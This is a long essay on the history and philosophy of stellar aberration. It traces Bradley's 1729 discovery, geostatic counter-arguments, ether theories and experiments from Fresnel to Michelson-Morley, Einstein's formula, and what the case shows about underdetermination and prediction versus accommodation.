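Bradley tested his law only on stars that passed near his zenith. But that strip of sky circles the celestial pole, so it includes stars in very different positions relative to the Earth's orbit, and all eight in his letter gave nearly the same constant. Manfredi's timings soon confirmed the east–west part of the movement.

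Bradley also reported that stars close together in the sky shift alike even when one is much brighter than the other. But brightness was his only clue to distance, and a star might look faint because it is small rather than far away. So in 1729 there was good evidence that the constant of aberration is the same for stars of every brightness, but a geostatic astronomer could exploit the weaker evidence that it is the same at every distance.

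### The prediction from Jupiter's moons

Rømer's work on Jupiter's moons had not convinced every astronomer that light takes time to travel. Koberlein, in *line of sight*, credits Bradley's measurement with ending the doubt. But if aberration was astronomers' only reason to believe that light takes time to travel, and they explained aberration by the Earth's motion, they could not use the travel time as independent evidence that the Earth moves.

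The eclipses of Jupiter's moons avoid this circularity, because their delays depend only on the distance between Jupiter and the Earth. Tycho's system gives the same distance as Copernicus's on every date. A Tychonic astronomer could therefore accept all of Rømer's reasoning and say that the light was crossing the Sun's orbit instead of the Earth's. If he denied that light takes time, he would need one explanation for why the eclipses come late when Jupiter is far away and another for the movement of the stars.

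The light time from the Sun gives the constant of aberration directly. While light travels from the Sun to the Earth, the Earth moves a short distance along its orbit. Seen from the Sun, that distance covers an angle equal to the Earth's speed divided by the speed of light, which is also the constant of aberration. A full circle contains 1,296,000″ and a year contains 525,960 minutes, so

constant of aberration = 1,296,000″ × light time in minutes ÷ 525,960,

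or about 2.46″ for every minute of light time. The earlier estimates of 7 and 11 minutes therefore give the range of 17″ to 27″, within which Bradley's 20.2″ fell.

The observed figure could have fallen far outside even that wide range. To explain the geometry in his letter, Bradley used the example of light moving 1,000 times faster than the observer, which would shift a star by about 3½ arcminutes. The earlier star observations didn't rule out a shift of 2″ either. The hypothesis also predicted, independently of the eclipse timings, the direction in which each star should move and the date on which it should turn back.

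The same figures show how the Earth and Sun share their yearly motion. If both circled a point halfway between them, with the planets still going round the Sun, every planet would appear exactly where it does now. But the Earth would move at half its Copernican speed, and the constant would be between 9″ and 14″. If the Earth stood still, there would be no aberration. A constant of 20.2″ therefore requires the Earth to do all or nearly all of the moving.

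Observations of the Sun could not have shown whether the Earth moves. If the Earth is at rest and the Sun circles it, the Sun moves about 20″ across the sky while its light travels to the Earth, so an observer sees it about 20″ behind its present position. If the Earth moves, aberration shifts the Sun's apparent position backwards by the same amount. Astronomers had to observe the stars, which have no yearly motion in the Tychonic system.

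### Moving the stars instead

An astronomer who believed the Earth was at rest could suppose that the stars really move. In *Truth in Science* (2003), Gingerich considers a similar reply on behalf of Cardinal Roberto Bellarmine, the leading Catholic theologian of Galileo's time. Bellarmine wrote in 1615 that showing how a moving Earth would account for the appearances is not the same as showing that it moves. Gingerich doubts that even the discovery of parallax would have persuaded Bellarmine, because he could have given each star its own small yearly circle. A modern reader may object that a single moving Earth is simpler, but Gingerich answers that the preference for simple explanations is a tool of persuasion and not a law of physics.

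Gingerich is writing about parallax, but someone could reply to aberration in the same way. The most natural version of this reply has the stars share the Sun's yearly motion. If the Sun circles a resting Earth and the stars keep fixed places relative to the Sun, each star must also move in a yearly circle with a radius of one Earth–Sun distance.

If the Earth is at rest and light travels in straight lines, an observer sees a star in the direction it had when the light left it. A star moving in a circle would then appear to shift by the circle's radius divided by the star's distance, which is the same shift that parallax would produce. For Gamma Draconis this is 0.021″, nearly a thousand times smaller than the shift Bradley observed.

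Parallax cannot match both the size and the dates of the observed shift at any single distance, even allowing for the time light takes to arrive. If a star's light took three months to reach us, we would see its yearly parallax circle three months late, as aberration requires. But the star would be about 15,800 Earth–Sun distances away and would shift by only 13″. To shift by 20.5″, it would have to be about 10,000 Earth–Sun distances away, and its light would reach us after 58 days, too soon to give the right dates.

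A better reply is that the stars have a yearly motion of their own. Suppose they all lie on one sphere, as astronomers had traditionally believed, and the whole sphere moves round a small circle once a year without rotating. If the circle's radius is about 1/10,000 of the sphere's, every star shifts towards the same point of the sky, by 20″ times the sine of its angle from that point. This reproduces Bradley's law as closely as he could measure it. It needs a single motion for all the stars, and his observations could not have refuted it.

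However, the astronomer would have to choose the size and timing of the sphere's motion to match what Bradley saw. The sphere could just as easily have moved ten times as far, or reached its limits in different months. He would also have no reason to expect any connection with Jupiter's moons, so the agreement between 20.2″ and the eclipse timings would be a coincidence. This reply was clearly ad hoc, though it was probably the best geostatic one available in 1729.

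The reply is much less plausible if the stars are at different distances, because each star then needs a circle with a radius of about 1/10,000 of its distance from the Earth. For 61 Cygni, using Bessel's parallax, that radius is about 65 Earth–Sun distances. For Gamma Draconis it is about 970.

The stars' circular motions would also have to be out of step with one another. Light takes about ten years to reach the Earth from 61 Cygni and about 155 years from Gamma Draconis, yet observers see both stars follow the same law on the same dates. Each star's motion would therefore have to run ahead by exactly the time its light takes to reach the Earth. An observer near another star would see the motions out of step, so the arrangement would work only for people on the Earth.

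The stars would also have to move very fast. Gamma Draconis would travel around its yearly circle at about a tenth of the speed of light, and any star more than about 1,600 light-years away would have to travel faster than light, which modern physics rules out. But this would not have worried a strict follower of Tycho, who already believed that the stars circle the Earth every day, which requires far greater speeds.

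He could also reject the distances, because astronomers derive them from parallax by assuming that the Earth goes round the Sun. But since 1838 he has had to explain the parallaxes too. He therefore needs two yearly motions for each star, three months out of step, one producing a shift that varies between stars and the other a shift that is the same for all.

### The evidence of double stars

Although motion is relative, a star moving past a resting Earth at 29.8 km per second would not show the same 20.5″ as a resting star seen from an Earth moving at that speed. A yearly circle with a radius of one Earth–Sun distance, on which a star would move at just that speed, is therefore too small to explain the aberration. Double stars are the evidence for this. The two members of a pair orbit each other, so they move at different velocities, but they lie at practically the same distance and in the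 same direction, and they show the same aberration.

The Belgian astronomer Houzeau argued that a double star's motion through space distorts its apparent orbit, and he hoped this would explain irregularities in the measured separations of 61 Cygni and 70 Ophiuchi. The English astronomer John Herschel replied in *Schreiben des Herrn Baronets Herschel an den Herausgeber* (1844) that an observer at rest sees a moving star in the direction it lay when its light left it, whatever its speed at that moment. If the light takes a hundred years to arrive, the observer sees both members of the pair as they were a hundred years ago, in their true arrangement.

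Herschel added that aberration caused by the observer's motion is the same whether the star moves or not. He thought astronomers often confused this effect with those of the light's travel time because they used one word for both. He proposed to keep "aberration" for the effect of the observer's motion and to call the others "equations of light". His reasoning relied on the wave theory, in which light travels at the same speed whether or not its source is moving.

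The two stars of Mizar A, in the Great Bear, provide a test of whether aberration depends on the relative velocity of star and observer. They are so close together that astronomers first recognized the pair from its spectrum, which also reveals how fast the stars move. *Relativity and Aberration* (2019) calculates that if aberration did depend on relative velocity, the stars would appear 1′10″ apart, which corresponds to a difference in velocity of about 100 km per second. A person with sharp sight could see a gap that wide without a telescope, but no such gap appears. *Special Relativity* (2020) states more generally that the members of binary stars show the same aberration as other stars.

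A star's speed therefore cannot replace the Earth's speed in Bradley's explanation. If the Earth is at rest and light travels straight to it, a star's direction from the Earth must actually change by 20″ to appear to change by that much. Gamma Draconis would have to shift by the full 970 Earth–Sun distances.

According to Liebscher and Brosche (1998), in *Three traps in stellar aberration*, several physicists and astronomers in the 1920s concluded instead that the missing separation in double stars refuted Einstein's theory of relativity. They believed that if only relative velocity matters, the star's motion must count as much as the observer's. Liebscher and Brosche add that the misunderstanding still appears in textbooks.

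MathPages' *Did Einstein Misunderstand Aberration?* explains why double stars are no evidence that the Earth has an absolute velocity. It considers two stars that move in opposite directions and send light to the Earth from the same place. For an observer travelling with either star, the Earth is moving, so the light has to leave at a slant to meet it. The slant is different for each star, but when Einstein's formula converts each direction into the direction seen from the Earth, the difference in slant exactly cancels the difference in velocity. Both stars therefore appear in the same place.

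### A change of velocity

If the motion of the star drops out and the motion of the Earth remains, aberration may seem to measure how fast the Earth moves through space itself. A physicist named Sardin proposed in 2001 to build a speedometer on this principle. Kassner (2001), in *Why the Bradley aberration cannot be used to measure absolute speeds*, showed that it would not work. Nobody observes the true direction of a star and compares it with the apparent one. Astronomers compare two apparent directions, seen from the same Earth at different times of year. For an observer whose velocity changes along one line, the two directions satisfy

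tan (θ₂/2) = tan (θ₁/2) × √((c − V) ÷ (c + V)).

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles between the star and the line of motion on the two dates, c is the speed of light, and V is the observer's velocity on the second date relative to the first. The star's velocity cancels out if it is the same at both observations. From March to September the Earth reverses direction, so V is twice 29.8, or 59.6 km per second. A star at right angles to the motion in March then shifts by 41″, the full width of Bradley's circle.

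Steady motion that the Earth shares with the Sun has no effect on V. It displaces the stars by a constant amount, so nobody can notice the displacement. In Sardin's device, the light source would have moved with the observer. Kassner calculated that its light would then arrive at the same angle at every speed.

Aberration therefore shows that the Earth's velocity changes over the year. The Earth moves at about 30 km per second relative to the Sun, and the direction of this motion turns through a full circle each year. Aberration does not show that the Sun is at rest or give the Earth an absolute speed.

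### What Newton had left open

Most English astronomers already accepted the Earth's orbit because of Newton's work. One could therefore object that Newton had settled the question in 1687, and that Bradley's discovery only confirmed a result no competent astronomer still doubted.

But Newton knew of a gap in his argument that a massive Sun cannot circle a small Earth. By a corollary to his laws of motion, bodies that all receive the same acceleration in the same direction move among themselves exactly as they would without that acceleration. *Newtonian Relativity*, a talk on the history of the *Principia*, describes an unpublished page, which it dates to the early 1690s, where Newton applied this corollary to the Tychonic system. The page contains a "Proposition 43" meant for the end of the *Principia*.

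In that proposition Newton stated that for the Earth to be at rest, a second force would have to act on every body in addition to gravity as he had described it. This force would give every body the same acceleration, equal and opposite to the Earth's acceleration towards the Sun. The two forces on the Earth would balance, so it could stand still while the Sun went round it and took the planets along. The planets would appear exactly where they do in the Copernican system.

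Such a force would be very odd. No known body exerts it, although Newton's third law requires every force to be paired with an equal and opposite one. Its direction would have to turn once a year to stay parallel to the line between the Earth and the Sun, and its strength would have to vary by more than 6 per cent as their distance changed. Newton had good reason to think that no such force exists, but no observation that ruled it out. He never printed the proposition. The talk suggests that he may not have wanted to concede anything to Leibniz, who held that there was no fact of the matter about whether Copernicus or Tycho was right.

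Aberration rules out the most modest version of this idea, in which the force acts only on the Sun, the planets and the other bodies of the solar system. The Earth and the stars would then both be at rest, and observers on Earth would see no aberration. None of the planetary observations could have excluded that version, so Bradley's result added to Newton's case.

A more extreme version can reproduce aberration, but only if the force also acts on the stars and on light while it is travelling. Seen from the resting Earth, light from a star at the pole of the ecliptic would then follow a stretched corkscrew with a radius of one Earth–Sun distance and turns one light-year long, or 63,241 Earth–Sun distances. This path would slope by 2π ÷ 63,241, or about 1 part in 10,065, so the light would arrive at an angle of 20.5″.

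This account is an exception to the claim that every geostatic account needs a special adjustment for aberration. Once the force acts on everything, including light, the account gives the correct size and dates for aberration, because the force gives every star, planet and ray of light the reverse of the motion that Copernicus gave the Earth. An astronomer who used this account would do the Copernican calculation and then subtract the Earth's motion from the answer.

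*Newtonian Relativity* accepts aberration as evidence that the Earth orbits relative to the fixed stars, but similarly points out that ruling out the force altogether would require showing that the stars do not share the motion it causes. Bessel's discovery of parallax did not show this either.

The case for a moving Earth therefore depends on both Bradley's and Newton's work. To explain aberration, a geostatic astronomer must extend the force to the whole universe, and Newton's physics provides no source for such a force. Gingerich similarly thinks that textbook demonstrations of the Earth's motion convince modern readers because they already have Newton's framework, which Bellarmine lacked.

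### Whether it changed minds

Whewell wrote that Bradley's theory was so sound that "no astronomer ever contested it". Astronomers soon began to correct their measurements for aberration and came to widely accept it as evidence that the Earth moves. Gualandi and Bonoli call it a milestone and a proof of the Earth's revolution around the Sun.

It is harder to say how many people changed their minds because of aberration. Astronomers could use Bradley's law to correct their measurements without accepting that the Earth moves, and Manfredi confirmed the law in print while calling the hypothesis behind it rash. In England, few people still needed convincing. Bradley expected no serious opposition on the Earth's motion, and if he was right about his readers, their agreement in 1729 mostly reflects what they already believed. If aberration changed professional opinion, it probably did so more on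 the speed of light, where some astronomers still had doubts.

The Catholic Church, the most important institution that still officially opposed the idea that the Earth moves, changed its policy slowly. Finocchiaro's *Retrying Galileo* dates a partial lifting of the ban on Galileo's *Dialogue* to 1741–1744 and a partial lifting of the ban on Copernicanism to 1757, the year of a report by a consultant named Lazzari. These steps came about 12 to 28 years after Bradley's letter, so it could have influenced them, but the timing is not evidence that it did.

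In 1820, more than ninety years after the letter, a priest named Giuseppe Settele asked permission to print an optics and astronomy textbook that referred to the Earth's motion. The censor refused, and Settele appealed to Pope Pius VII. *The Evidence Clinches the Case*, a lecture slide, says that the Church allowed Catholics to teach the Earth's motion as fact that year. The slide attributes the decision to Italian evidence from 1792 to 1806 and does not mention Bradley's work as a reason. A slide is weak evidence of the papal court's motives, but the ninety-year gap also suggests that aberration was not enough on its own to persuade the Church.

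Casanovas points out in *Giuseppe Settele and the final annulment of the decree of 1616* that Settele could have avoided the dispute by presenting the Earth's motion as only a supposition, since the censors would not have objected to that. Manfredi had done the same in Bologna in 1729.

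## How later theories of light changed the explanation

Bradley treated light as a stream of particles, and his diagram showed one falling through a tube. In the nineteenth century physicists replaced the particles with waves in an ether, a medium supposed to fill all space, and after 1905 they gave up the ether too. Teachers kept using the tube after physicists had abandoned the particles. In his lectures of 1867, Herschel still explained aberration by a drop falling down a moving tube.

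The tube picture doesn't show which part of the light's path matters. In 1753 the natural philosopher Melvill argued that the speed of light in Bradley's ratio must be its speed in the fluid of the observer's eye. Antonello (2014), in *Water-filled telescopes*, dismisses the idea because the tilt of the tube does not depend on what happens in the eye. But a similar question about the inside of the telescope took another century to settle.

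### Waves and a dragged ether

*On the Theory of Aberration* (Plummer, 1909) shows that waves can give the same angle as particles. Suppose a telescope moves sideways at speed v through an ether at rest. Its lens makes a flat wave from a star converge on a focus. While the light travels from the lens to the focus, the telescope moves on, so the image forms behind the centre of the field, displaced by the same angle v/c as in Bradley's tube.

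This explanation works only if the moving tube does not carry the ether inside it along. In 1845 the Cambridge mathematician George Stokes pointed out in *On the Aberration of Light* that the ether would then have to pass freely through the telescope and the Earth itself, which he called a "rather startling hypothesis".

The obvious alternative, an ether dragged along by the Earth, should produce no aberration. Light in the tube would share the telescope's motion, and the image would form in the centre. If the ether simply slid sideways in layers, faster near the ground than higher up, the light would not turn on its way down either. Each layer would carry every part of the wave sideways by the same amount, so the wave would keep facing the same way.

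### Fresnel's partial drag

The French physicist Augustin-Jean Fresnel explained aberration by assuming that the ether outside the telescope was at rest. He also proposed that transparent bodies partially drag the ether inside them, to explain a different experiment that François Arago had carried out in Paris in 1810.

Arago was testing the particle theory. Particles from a star ahead of the Earth should enter a prism faster than particles from a star behind it, so the glass should bend them less. Weinstein (2025), in *From Drag to Invariance*, quotes Arago's estimate that a change in speed of 1 part in 10,186 should alter the bending by 6″. That ratio corresponds to a constant of aberration of 20.25″, Bradley's value. Arago found no change. He kept the particle theory by supposing that stars emit light at many speeds and that the eye detects only a narrow range of them.

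Weinstein thinks the expected effect was too small for Arago's instruments to detect, which would make Arago's result weak evidence. But Plummer mentions that Mascart later did a wide range of more delicate experiments, and physicists still found no effect proportional to v/c.

Fresnel set out his explanation in a letter to Arago in 1818. Light travels n times more slowly in glass than in empty space, where n is the refractive index. Fresnel attributed this to denser ether, with n² times the density outside. He supposed that only the excess, n² − 1, moves with the glass, so that the ether inside has an average speed of

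v × (n² − 1) ÷ n² = v × (1 − 1/n²).

The glass carries light along at this fraction of the glass's speed, which is just enough to prevent Arago's prism from revealing the Earth's motion. In water, where n is about 4/3, the fraction is 7/16. In air it is less than a thousandth, so an ordinary telescope should show the full aberration.

Fresnel had devised the drag to explain a result he already knew, as *Arago (1810)*, a modern paper on the prism experiment, stresses. Hippolyte Fizeau tested it independently in 1851. He sent two beams of light through tubes of fast-flowing water, one with the current and one against it, and recombined them to form a pattern of bright and dark fringes. When he reversed the flow, the fringes moved by the amount Fresnel's fraction required. They would not have moved if there were no drag, and full drag would have moved them more than twice as far.

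Fizeau confirmed the coefficient, but the mechanism behind it remained doubtful. *Reconsidering Experiments* (2017) objects that the coefficient alone does not explain aberration, because it does not specify how the ether takes part in the light's motion. The refractive index also varies slightly with colour, so each colour would need a different amount of dragged ether.

### Stokes's full drag

Stokes wanted an ether that moves with the Earth at its surface and is at rest farther out. To recover aberration, he needed the waves to turn on their way down. A wave turns if the ether carries one side of it forwards faster than the other. Take a star at right angles to the Earth's motion, and let z be distance along the light's path and x distance in the direction the Earth is moving. If the ether moves with speed w along z and u along x, the wave turns through a total angle of

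(1/c) × ∫ (∂w/∂x) dz.

If the ether moves at random, this gives a complicated law, as Stokes admitted. He therefore assumed that no part of the ether rotates as it flows, which makes ∂w/∂x equal to ∂u/∂z. The integral is then the total change in u, from zero in distant space to v at the ground. The wave turns through an angle v/c, and the star appears displaced in the direction of the Earth's motion, as Bradley found.

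The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz later showed that these assumptions conflict. The conflict is easiest to see if the ether cannot be compressed. If such an ether flows without rotating and matches the Earth's velocity at every point on the Earth's surface, it must have that velocity everywhere. The change in u is then zero, so there is no aberration.

### A telescope full of water

Roger Boscovich, a Jesuit astronomer, proposed in 1766 comparing an ordinary telescope with one full of water. According to the particle theory, light travels faster in water, so it should spend less time in the tube and show a smaller aberration. If it traveled 4/3 as fast, the aberration constant would fall from 20.5″ to 15.4″.

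The astronomer Patrick Wilson realized in 1772 that this leaves out refraction. When the observer tilts the tube, light from the star strikes the water at a slant, and the water reduces that slant by a factor of n. For the light to stay on the axis,

tilt ÷ n = sideways speed of the tube relative to the medium carrying the light ÷ speed of light in water.

For particles, the right-hand side is v/(nc). The two factors of n cancel, so the tilt is v/c whether the tube holds water or air.

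Light waves travel more slowly in water, at c/n. If the ether in the water stays at rest, the telescope's tilt becomes n²v/c. With Fresnel's drag, the water carries the light sideways at v(1 − 1/n²), so the tube moves sideways only v/n² faster than the light, and the tilt returns to v/c. The table gives the predicted constant of aberration for a water-filled telescope under each explanation.

| Theory of light | Refraction at the water included? | Constant expected |
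|---|---|---|
| Particles | No | 15.4″ |
| Particles | Yes | 20.5″ |
| Waves, ether in the water at rest | No | 27.3″ |
| Waves, ether in the water at rest | Yes | About 36″ |
| Waves, Fresnel's partial drag | Yes | 20.5″ |

Michelson and Morley's *On the relative motion of the earth and the luminiferous æther* (1887) argued that the wave theory predicted a third more aberration in a telescope filled with water, whereas experiments had found no change. It added that the particle theory was in greater difficulty, because it could match the observations only if the moving water carried the light in the opposite direction. Wilson had already shown that the particle theory did not need this assumption.

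Weinstein argues that the water could not have mattered on any theory, because the light's direction relative to the telescope is fixed before the light enters the water. That is correct if light behaves in moving water as it does in water at rest. In an ether theory, this does not follow automatically. It holds to first order in v/c only if the water drags the light by the amount Fresnel proposed.

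In 1867 the German astronomer Wilhelm Klinkerfues put an eight-inch column of water in a telescope. He expected the water to increase the aberration by 8″ and, from only a few measurements, reported an increase of 7.1″. To check this claim, George Biddell Airy, the Astronomer Royal, had a vertical telescope built with 35.3 inches of water in its tube. He pointed it at Gamma Draconis, the same star Bradley had observed.

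Airy needed only the water-filled telescope, because aberration shifts the star in opposite directions in March and September. He subtracted the star's measured zenith distance from its declination in the *Nautical Almanac*, which already allowed for ordinary aberration, to get the latitude of his instrument. If the water increased the aberration, the spring and autumn latitudes would differ. Under Klinkerfues's hypothesis, the star would shift by an extra 15″ in each direction, so the two latitudes would differ by 30″.

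Airy obtained 51° 28′ 34.4″ from the spring observations and 51° 28′ 33.6″ from the autumn ones. The difference of 0.8″ is less than a thirtieth of what the hypothesis required. In *On a supposed alteration in the amount of astronomical aberration of light*, Airy (1871) called the hypothesis "untenable". The telescope remained in use until July 1873, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Zenith sector*.

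Wilson had predicted Airy's result from the particle theory and Fresnel from the wave theory, so it could not be used to choose between them. It was evidence against an ether that stays at rest inside the water. Antonello thinks full knowledge of the earlier literature would have made the experiment unnecessary.

### The missing ether wind

Fresnel's theory also required the Earth to move through the ether at about 30 km per second, so an ether wind should blow through every laboratory. Michelson and Morley looked for it in 1887. They split a beam of light in two and sent the halves out and back at right angles, using mirrors to lengthen each path to about 11 metres. Light should take slightly longer to travel against the wind and back with it than to cross it and return. Turning the apparatus, which floated on mercury, should therefore have moved the interference fringes by about 0.4 of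 their spacing.

The fringes moved less than a twentieth of the predicted distance. Michelson and Morley concluded that the ether near the ground moves past the Earth at less than a quarter of the Earth's orbital speed, and probably less than a sixth. They considered this enough "entirely to refute Fresnel's explanation of aberration". They could not adopt Stokes's explanation instead, because of Lorentz's objection.

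A stationary Earth would also have produced their result, but if the Earth were at rest in a motionless ether, the fixed stars would show no aberration. Together, their result and stellar aberration were therefore a problem for theories of the ether and did not support a stationary Earth. Lorentz kept a completely immobile ether and introduced "local time", a mathematical device that made the equations for moving bodies resemble those for bodies at rest.

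Einstein (1905) postulated that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in steady motion, and that light in empty space has the same speed c however its source moves. These postulates made an ether "superfluous". Aberration still occurs in this theory because two observers in relative motion assign different directions to the same ray, although they agree on its speed.

The water-filled telescope then needs no special explanation. Antonello quotes the physicist Wolfgang Pauli, who considered the experiment from the point of view of someone moving with the telescope. For that observer, the light travels straight along the tube, meets the water at right angles and does not bend. Wilson's argument for particles had worked for much the same reason.

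Fresnel's fraction also survived without the dragged ether. In relativity, light that moves at c/n through water has the following speed when the water flows the same way at speed v:

(c/n + v) ÷ (1 + v/nc) ≈ c/n + v(1 − 1/n²).

Einstein's 1905 paper already contained this rule for combining velocities, and he derived it again in 1907. *Lorentz, Poincaré, and Einstein* (2025) identifies Fresnel's drag as the rule's limit at low speeds.

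The physicist Robert Shankland reported that Einstein named aberration and Fizeau's measurements as the experimental results that had influenced him most. The two spoke long after 1905, so the report is better evidence that aberration influenced Einstein than of how much it did.

### Bradley's formula and Einstein's

Let θ be the angle between a star and the direction of the observer's motion, as someone at rest relative to the Sun would measure it. Let θ′ be the angle that the moving observer sees. Bradley's rule is

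sin (θ − θ′) = (v/c) × sin θ′.

Einstein's formula, rewritten for the direction of the star instead of the direction in which its light travels, is

cos θ′ = (cos θ + v/c) ÷ (1 + (v/c) cos θ).

Because v/c is only about 1/10,065, each can be expanded in powers of v/c. The shift θ − θ′ is then

Bradley: (v/c) sin θ − ½ (v/c)² sin 2θ + …

Einstein: (v/c) sin θ − ¼ (v/c)² sin 2θ + …

The first terms are identical and give 20.5″ for a star at right angles to the motion. The second terms differ by ¼ (v/c)² sin 2θ, which is largest, at 0.0005″, for a star 45° from the direction of motion. At 90° the second terms vanish, and the remaining difference is about a ten-millionth of an arcsecond.

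Einstein's formula for aberration differs from the classical one by at most about 0.0005″. No instrument of Bradley's century could have detected so small a difference, and the error in his constant was about 500 times as large. Modern satellites such as Gaia measure angles much smaller than 0.0005″, so astronomers who use their data need Einstein's formula.

### What relied on the old physics

To infer the Earth's changing velocity, Bradley needed light to take time to travel, a moving observer to see it shifted forwards by about v/c, and the star's own motion not to affect that shift. Observations of double stars later confirmed the last condition. His inference did not depend on light being made of particles, passing down a tube or travelling through an ether.

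Fresnel and Stokes derived the same shift, but their agreement adds little to the evidence. They already knew Bradley's law and designed their theories to reproduce it, and physicists would have rejected a theory of light that didn't. Aberration could not settle what light is, because the rival theories predicted the same stellar positions to within the accuracy of nineteenth-century telescopes. The experiments of Fizeau and of Michelson and Morley were better tests of the theories.

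Some of Bradley's other steps depended on his picture of light. He combined the velocities of light and the Earth by simple addition, which is only approximately correct. His diagram also uses the speed of light inside the telescope tube, whereas in relativity the relevant speed is that of light in empty space. For a tube full of air, the two speeds differ by only 0.03 per cent, which changes the constant of aberration by 0.006″, too little to affect his result.

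Later theories of light changed the meaning of Bradley's conclusion that light from all stars travels at the same speed. In the particle theory, stars could have emitted light at different speeds, so the conclusion was a discovery about the stars, and Arago was still testing it in 1810. In the wave theory, the ether determines the speed, and in relativity, the equality is a postulate.

Under Fresnel's ether theory, the Earth would also have had a definite speed through space, which relativity does not allow. Astronomers had never measured such a speed from the yearly aberration because, as Stokes noted in 1845, a steady motion of the whole solar system does not affect it.

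## When an effect nobody was looking for can settle a dispute

Aberration was an unsought effect, a real regularity that turned up in a study designed to detect something else. Most surprises in a laboratory or observatory settle nothing, because they come from faults in the apparatus or fit every rival theory equally well. An unsought effect gives good reason to prefer one theory if it meets four conditions:

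1. The effect is real. It clearly exceeds the known errors and persists when the instrument changes.
2. It follows one law across varied cases.
3. One of the rival theories implies its size from quantities that people have measured independently.
4. The other theories can match it only through an adjustment made for the purpose.

### The conditions and Bradley's evidence

Bradley put the first condition in practical terms in his letter of 1747, writing that an observer who knows the limits of his errors can safely attribute any change that plainly exceeds them to some other cause. Two different telescopes showed Gamma Draconis moving 39″, while Bradley's errors rarely reached 2″.

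The same condition was harder to meet for nutation, which is much slower. Bradley had to assume that his telescope's line of sight kept the same direction relative to its arc for twenty years, and he gave this as his reason for waiting so long to publish. He could confirm the assumption only when the stars returned to their expected places at the end of the cycle.

The second condition matters because several causes can usually explain a single case. A nodding of the Earth's axis could have explained the motion of Gamma Draconis alone, but the control star ruled that out. By 1729 Bradley had eight stars whose motions fit the same law.

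An effect can meet both of these conditions and still have no bearing on the dispute. Manfredi knew that the yearly shift of Sirius and Arcturus was real and was not parallax, but this favoured neither Copernicus nor Tycho, since nobody had derived such a shift from either system. The eclipses of Jupiter's moons connected the shift to the dispute, because they implied a constant of aberration between 17″ and 27″ if the Earth moved. The fourth condition is that the rival theory could not have done as well. A geostatic astronomer could set the whole sphere of stars moving in a small yearly circle, but he had to take the size and timing of the circle from Bradley's results.

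A rough calculation shows how much the last two conditions contribute. Suppose an astronomer who believed the Earth was at rest would have accepted any constant from zero to 60″, since Tycho's measurements would probably have revealed a larger shift. A moving Earth allowed a range only 10″ wide, so if every value in each range is equally likely, a result near 20″ was six times as probable on a moving Earth. The Earth's motion also fixed the dates on which each star turns back. If Bradley could check those dates to within ten days either way, they agreed within a window of 20 days out of 365, which multiplies the ratio by about 18, to more than 100. Other assumptions would give a different figure, but on any reasonable ones the dates were at least as important as the size.

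The third condition is stricter than some disputes require. Galileo's discovery of the phases of Venus counted against Ptolemy without a numerical prediction, because Ptolemy's arrangement could not produce the full set of phases. A numerical prediction matters when the rival theory can be adjusted to explain a new effect after its discovery.

Nutation, the second effect Bradley found without looking for it, did not meet the last two conditions. It was real and followed a law, and Machin's calculation matched its pattern, though his simplified method gave numbers that were too large. But even a perfect match would not have shown whether the Earth orbits the Sun, because nutation depends on the Earth's spin and the Moon's pull, which would be the same either way.

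### How equivalent theories come apart

Until Bradley's time, the Copernican and Tychonic systems were a case of contrastive underdetermination, since they fitted the available evidence equally well. Laudan and Leplin (1991), in *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination*, argue that nobody can be sure such a tie will last. They start from three claims that most philosophers of science accept: what counts as observable changes as instruments improve, theories usually yield predictions only with the help of auxiliary assumptions about the world and the apparatus, and scientists abandon and acquire such assumptions over time. A theory can therefore gain or lose observable consequences while the theory itself stays the same, so any finding that two theories have the same observable consequences is "contextual and defeasible".

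Astronomers gained both better instruments and a new auxiliary assumption before 1729. Graham's instruments made a shift of a few arcseconds observable. Finnegan quotes Bradley's remark that with a telescope no more exact than Hooke's, "we might yet have remained in great Uncertainty as to the Parallax". The new assumption was Rømer's, that light takes time to travel. Until 1676, astronomers had no well-supported way to derive aberration from the Earth's motion, and nobody made the derivation for half a century after it became possible. Bradley wrote in 1747 that the causes of these motions had always existed but nobody had worked out their effects in advance, so theory was "indebted to Practice, for the Discovery of some of its most elegant Deductions".

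The main objection to Laudan and Leplin is that they show only that a tie between theories may end, not that it will. Some rival theories seem designed to keep a tie from ending. One uses the universal force from Newton's unpublished proposition, which keeps the Earth at rest and still reproduces aberration if it also acts on the stars and on light. Laudan and Leplin concede that such cases are possible. But they observe that the contrived examples of equivalent theories always rely on the relativity of motion, as this one does, and they treat that relativity as a physical discovery that later evidence could overturn.

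Laudan and Leplin's own example compares two versions of Newton's physics, one with the universe's centre of mass at rest in absolute space and one with it moving steadily. They imagine that physicists discover a particle, the "bason", which only absolute motion produces. A defender of the resting universe could reply that basons arise spontaneously, or that motion produces antibasons that destroy them. He would then have to take the number of basons from experiment, whereas his opponent could explain it. They call this a disadvantage but accept that both theories would still fit all the observations. The geostatic astronomer who sets his sphere of stars moving by 20″ is in the same position. The fourth condition therefore identifies a theory with less support, not one that the evidence contradicts.

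Laudan and Leplin also argue that two theories with identical observable consequences can differ in how well the evidence supports them, because one may follow from a broader theory that has evidence of its own. Experiments on colliding bodies, for example, support Newton's third law, which the universal force breaks, so they count against that force even though they have nothing to do with astronomy. *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence* argues that theories which share all their observable consequences must also agree on much of their theoretical content, and that for a structural realist, who believes only what theories claim about the structure of the world, no difference remains between them. On that view, the theory with the universal force describes the moving Earth in different notation. On either view, Bradley's result still counts against the ordinary Tychonic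 system, which had a resting Earth and no such force.

### Evidence that a theory was built to fit

Bradley devised his explanation after completing a year of observations, in order to account for them. Some philosophers hold that evidence used in this way gives a theory little or no support. Others reply that the order of events is irrelevant.

Whewell thought that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance, while John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only the ignorant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces how philosophers later refined the question. If only facts unknown when a theory was proposed could support it, Mercury's orbit could not support Einstein's general relativity, because astronomers had known about the orbit's oddity for decades. Elie Zahar therefore proposed in 1973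 that a fact is novel if it did not belong to the "problem-situation" that governed the construction of the hypothesis. Other philosophers simplified this to whether the theorist had used the fact to build the theory.

The movements of Bradley's eight stars were not novel by either version. The eclipse timings arguably were, because he took from them only the idea that light has a finite speed and did not need the speed they gave to construct his law. Manfredi's east–west shifts were novel by any standard, because Bradley had measured only declination.

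One objection is that the test depends on how the theorist reached the theory. The philosopher Alan Musgrave pointed out that if two scientists reach the same theory by different routes, the same evidence would support it for one and not for the other. If an astronomer in 1700 had combined Rømer's figure with the Earth's orbit and predicted a yearly shift of about 20″, it would be strange for the observations of Gamma Draconis to support his theory but not Bradley's identical one.

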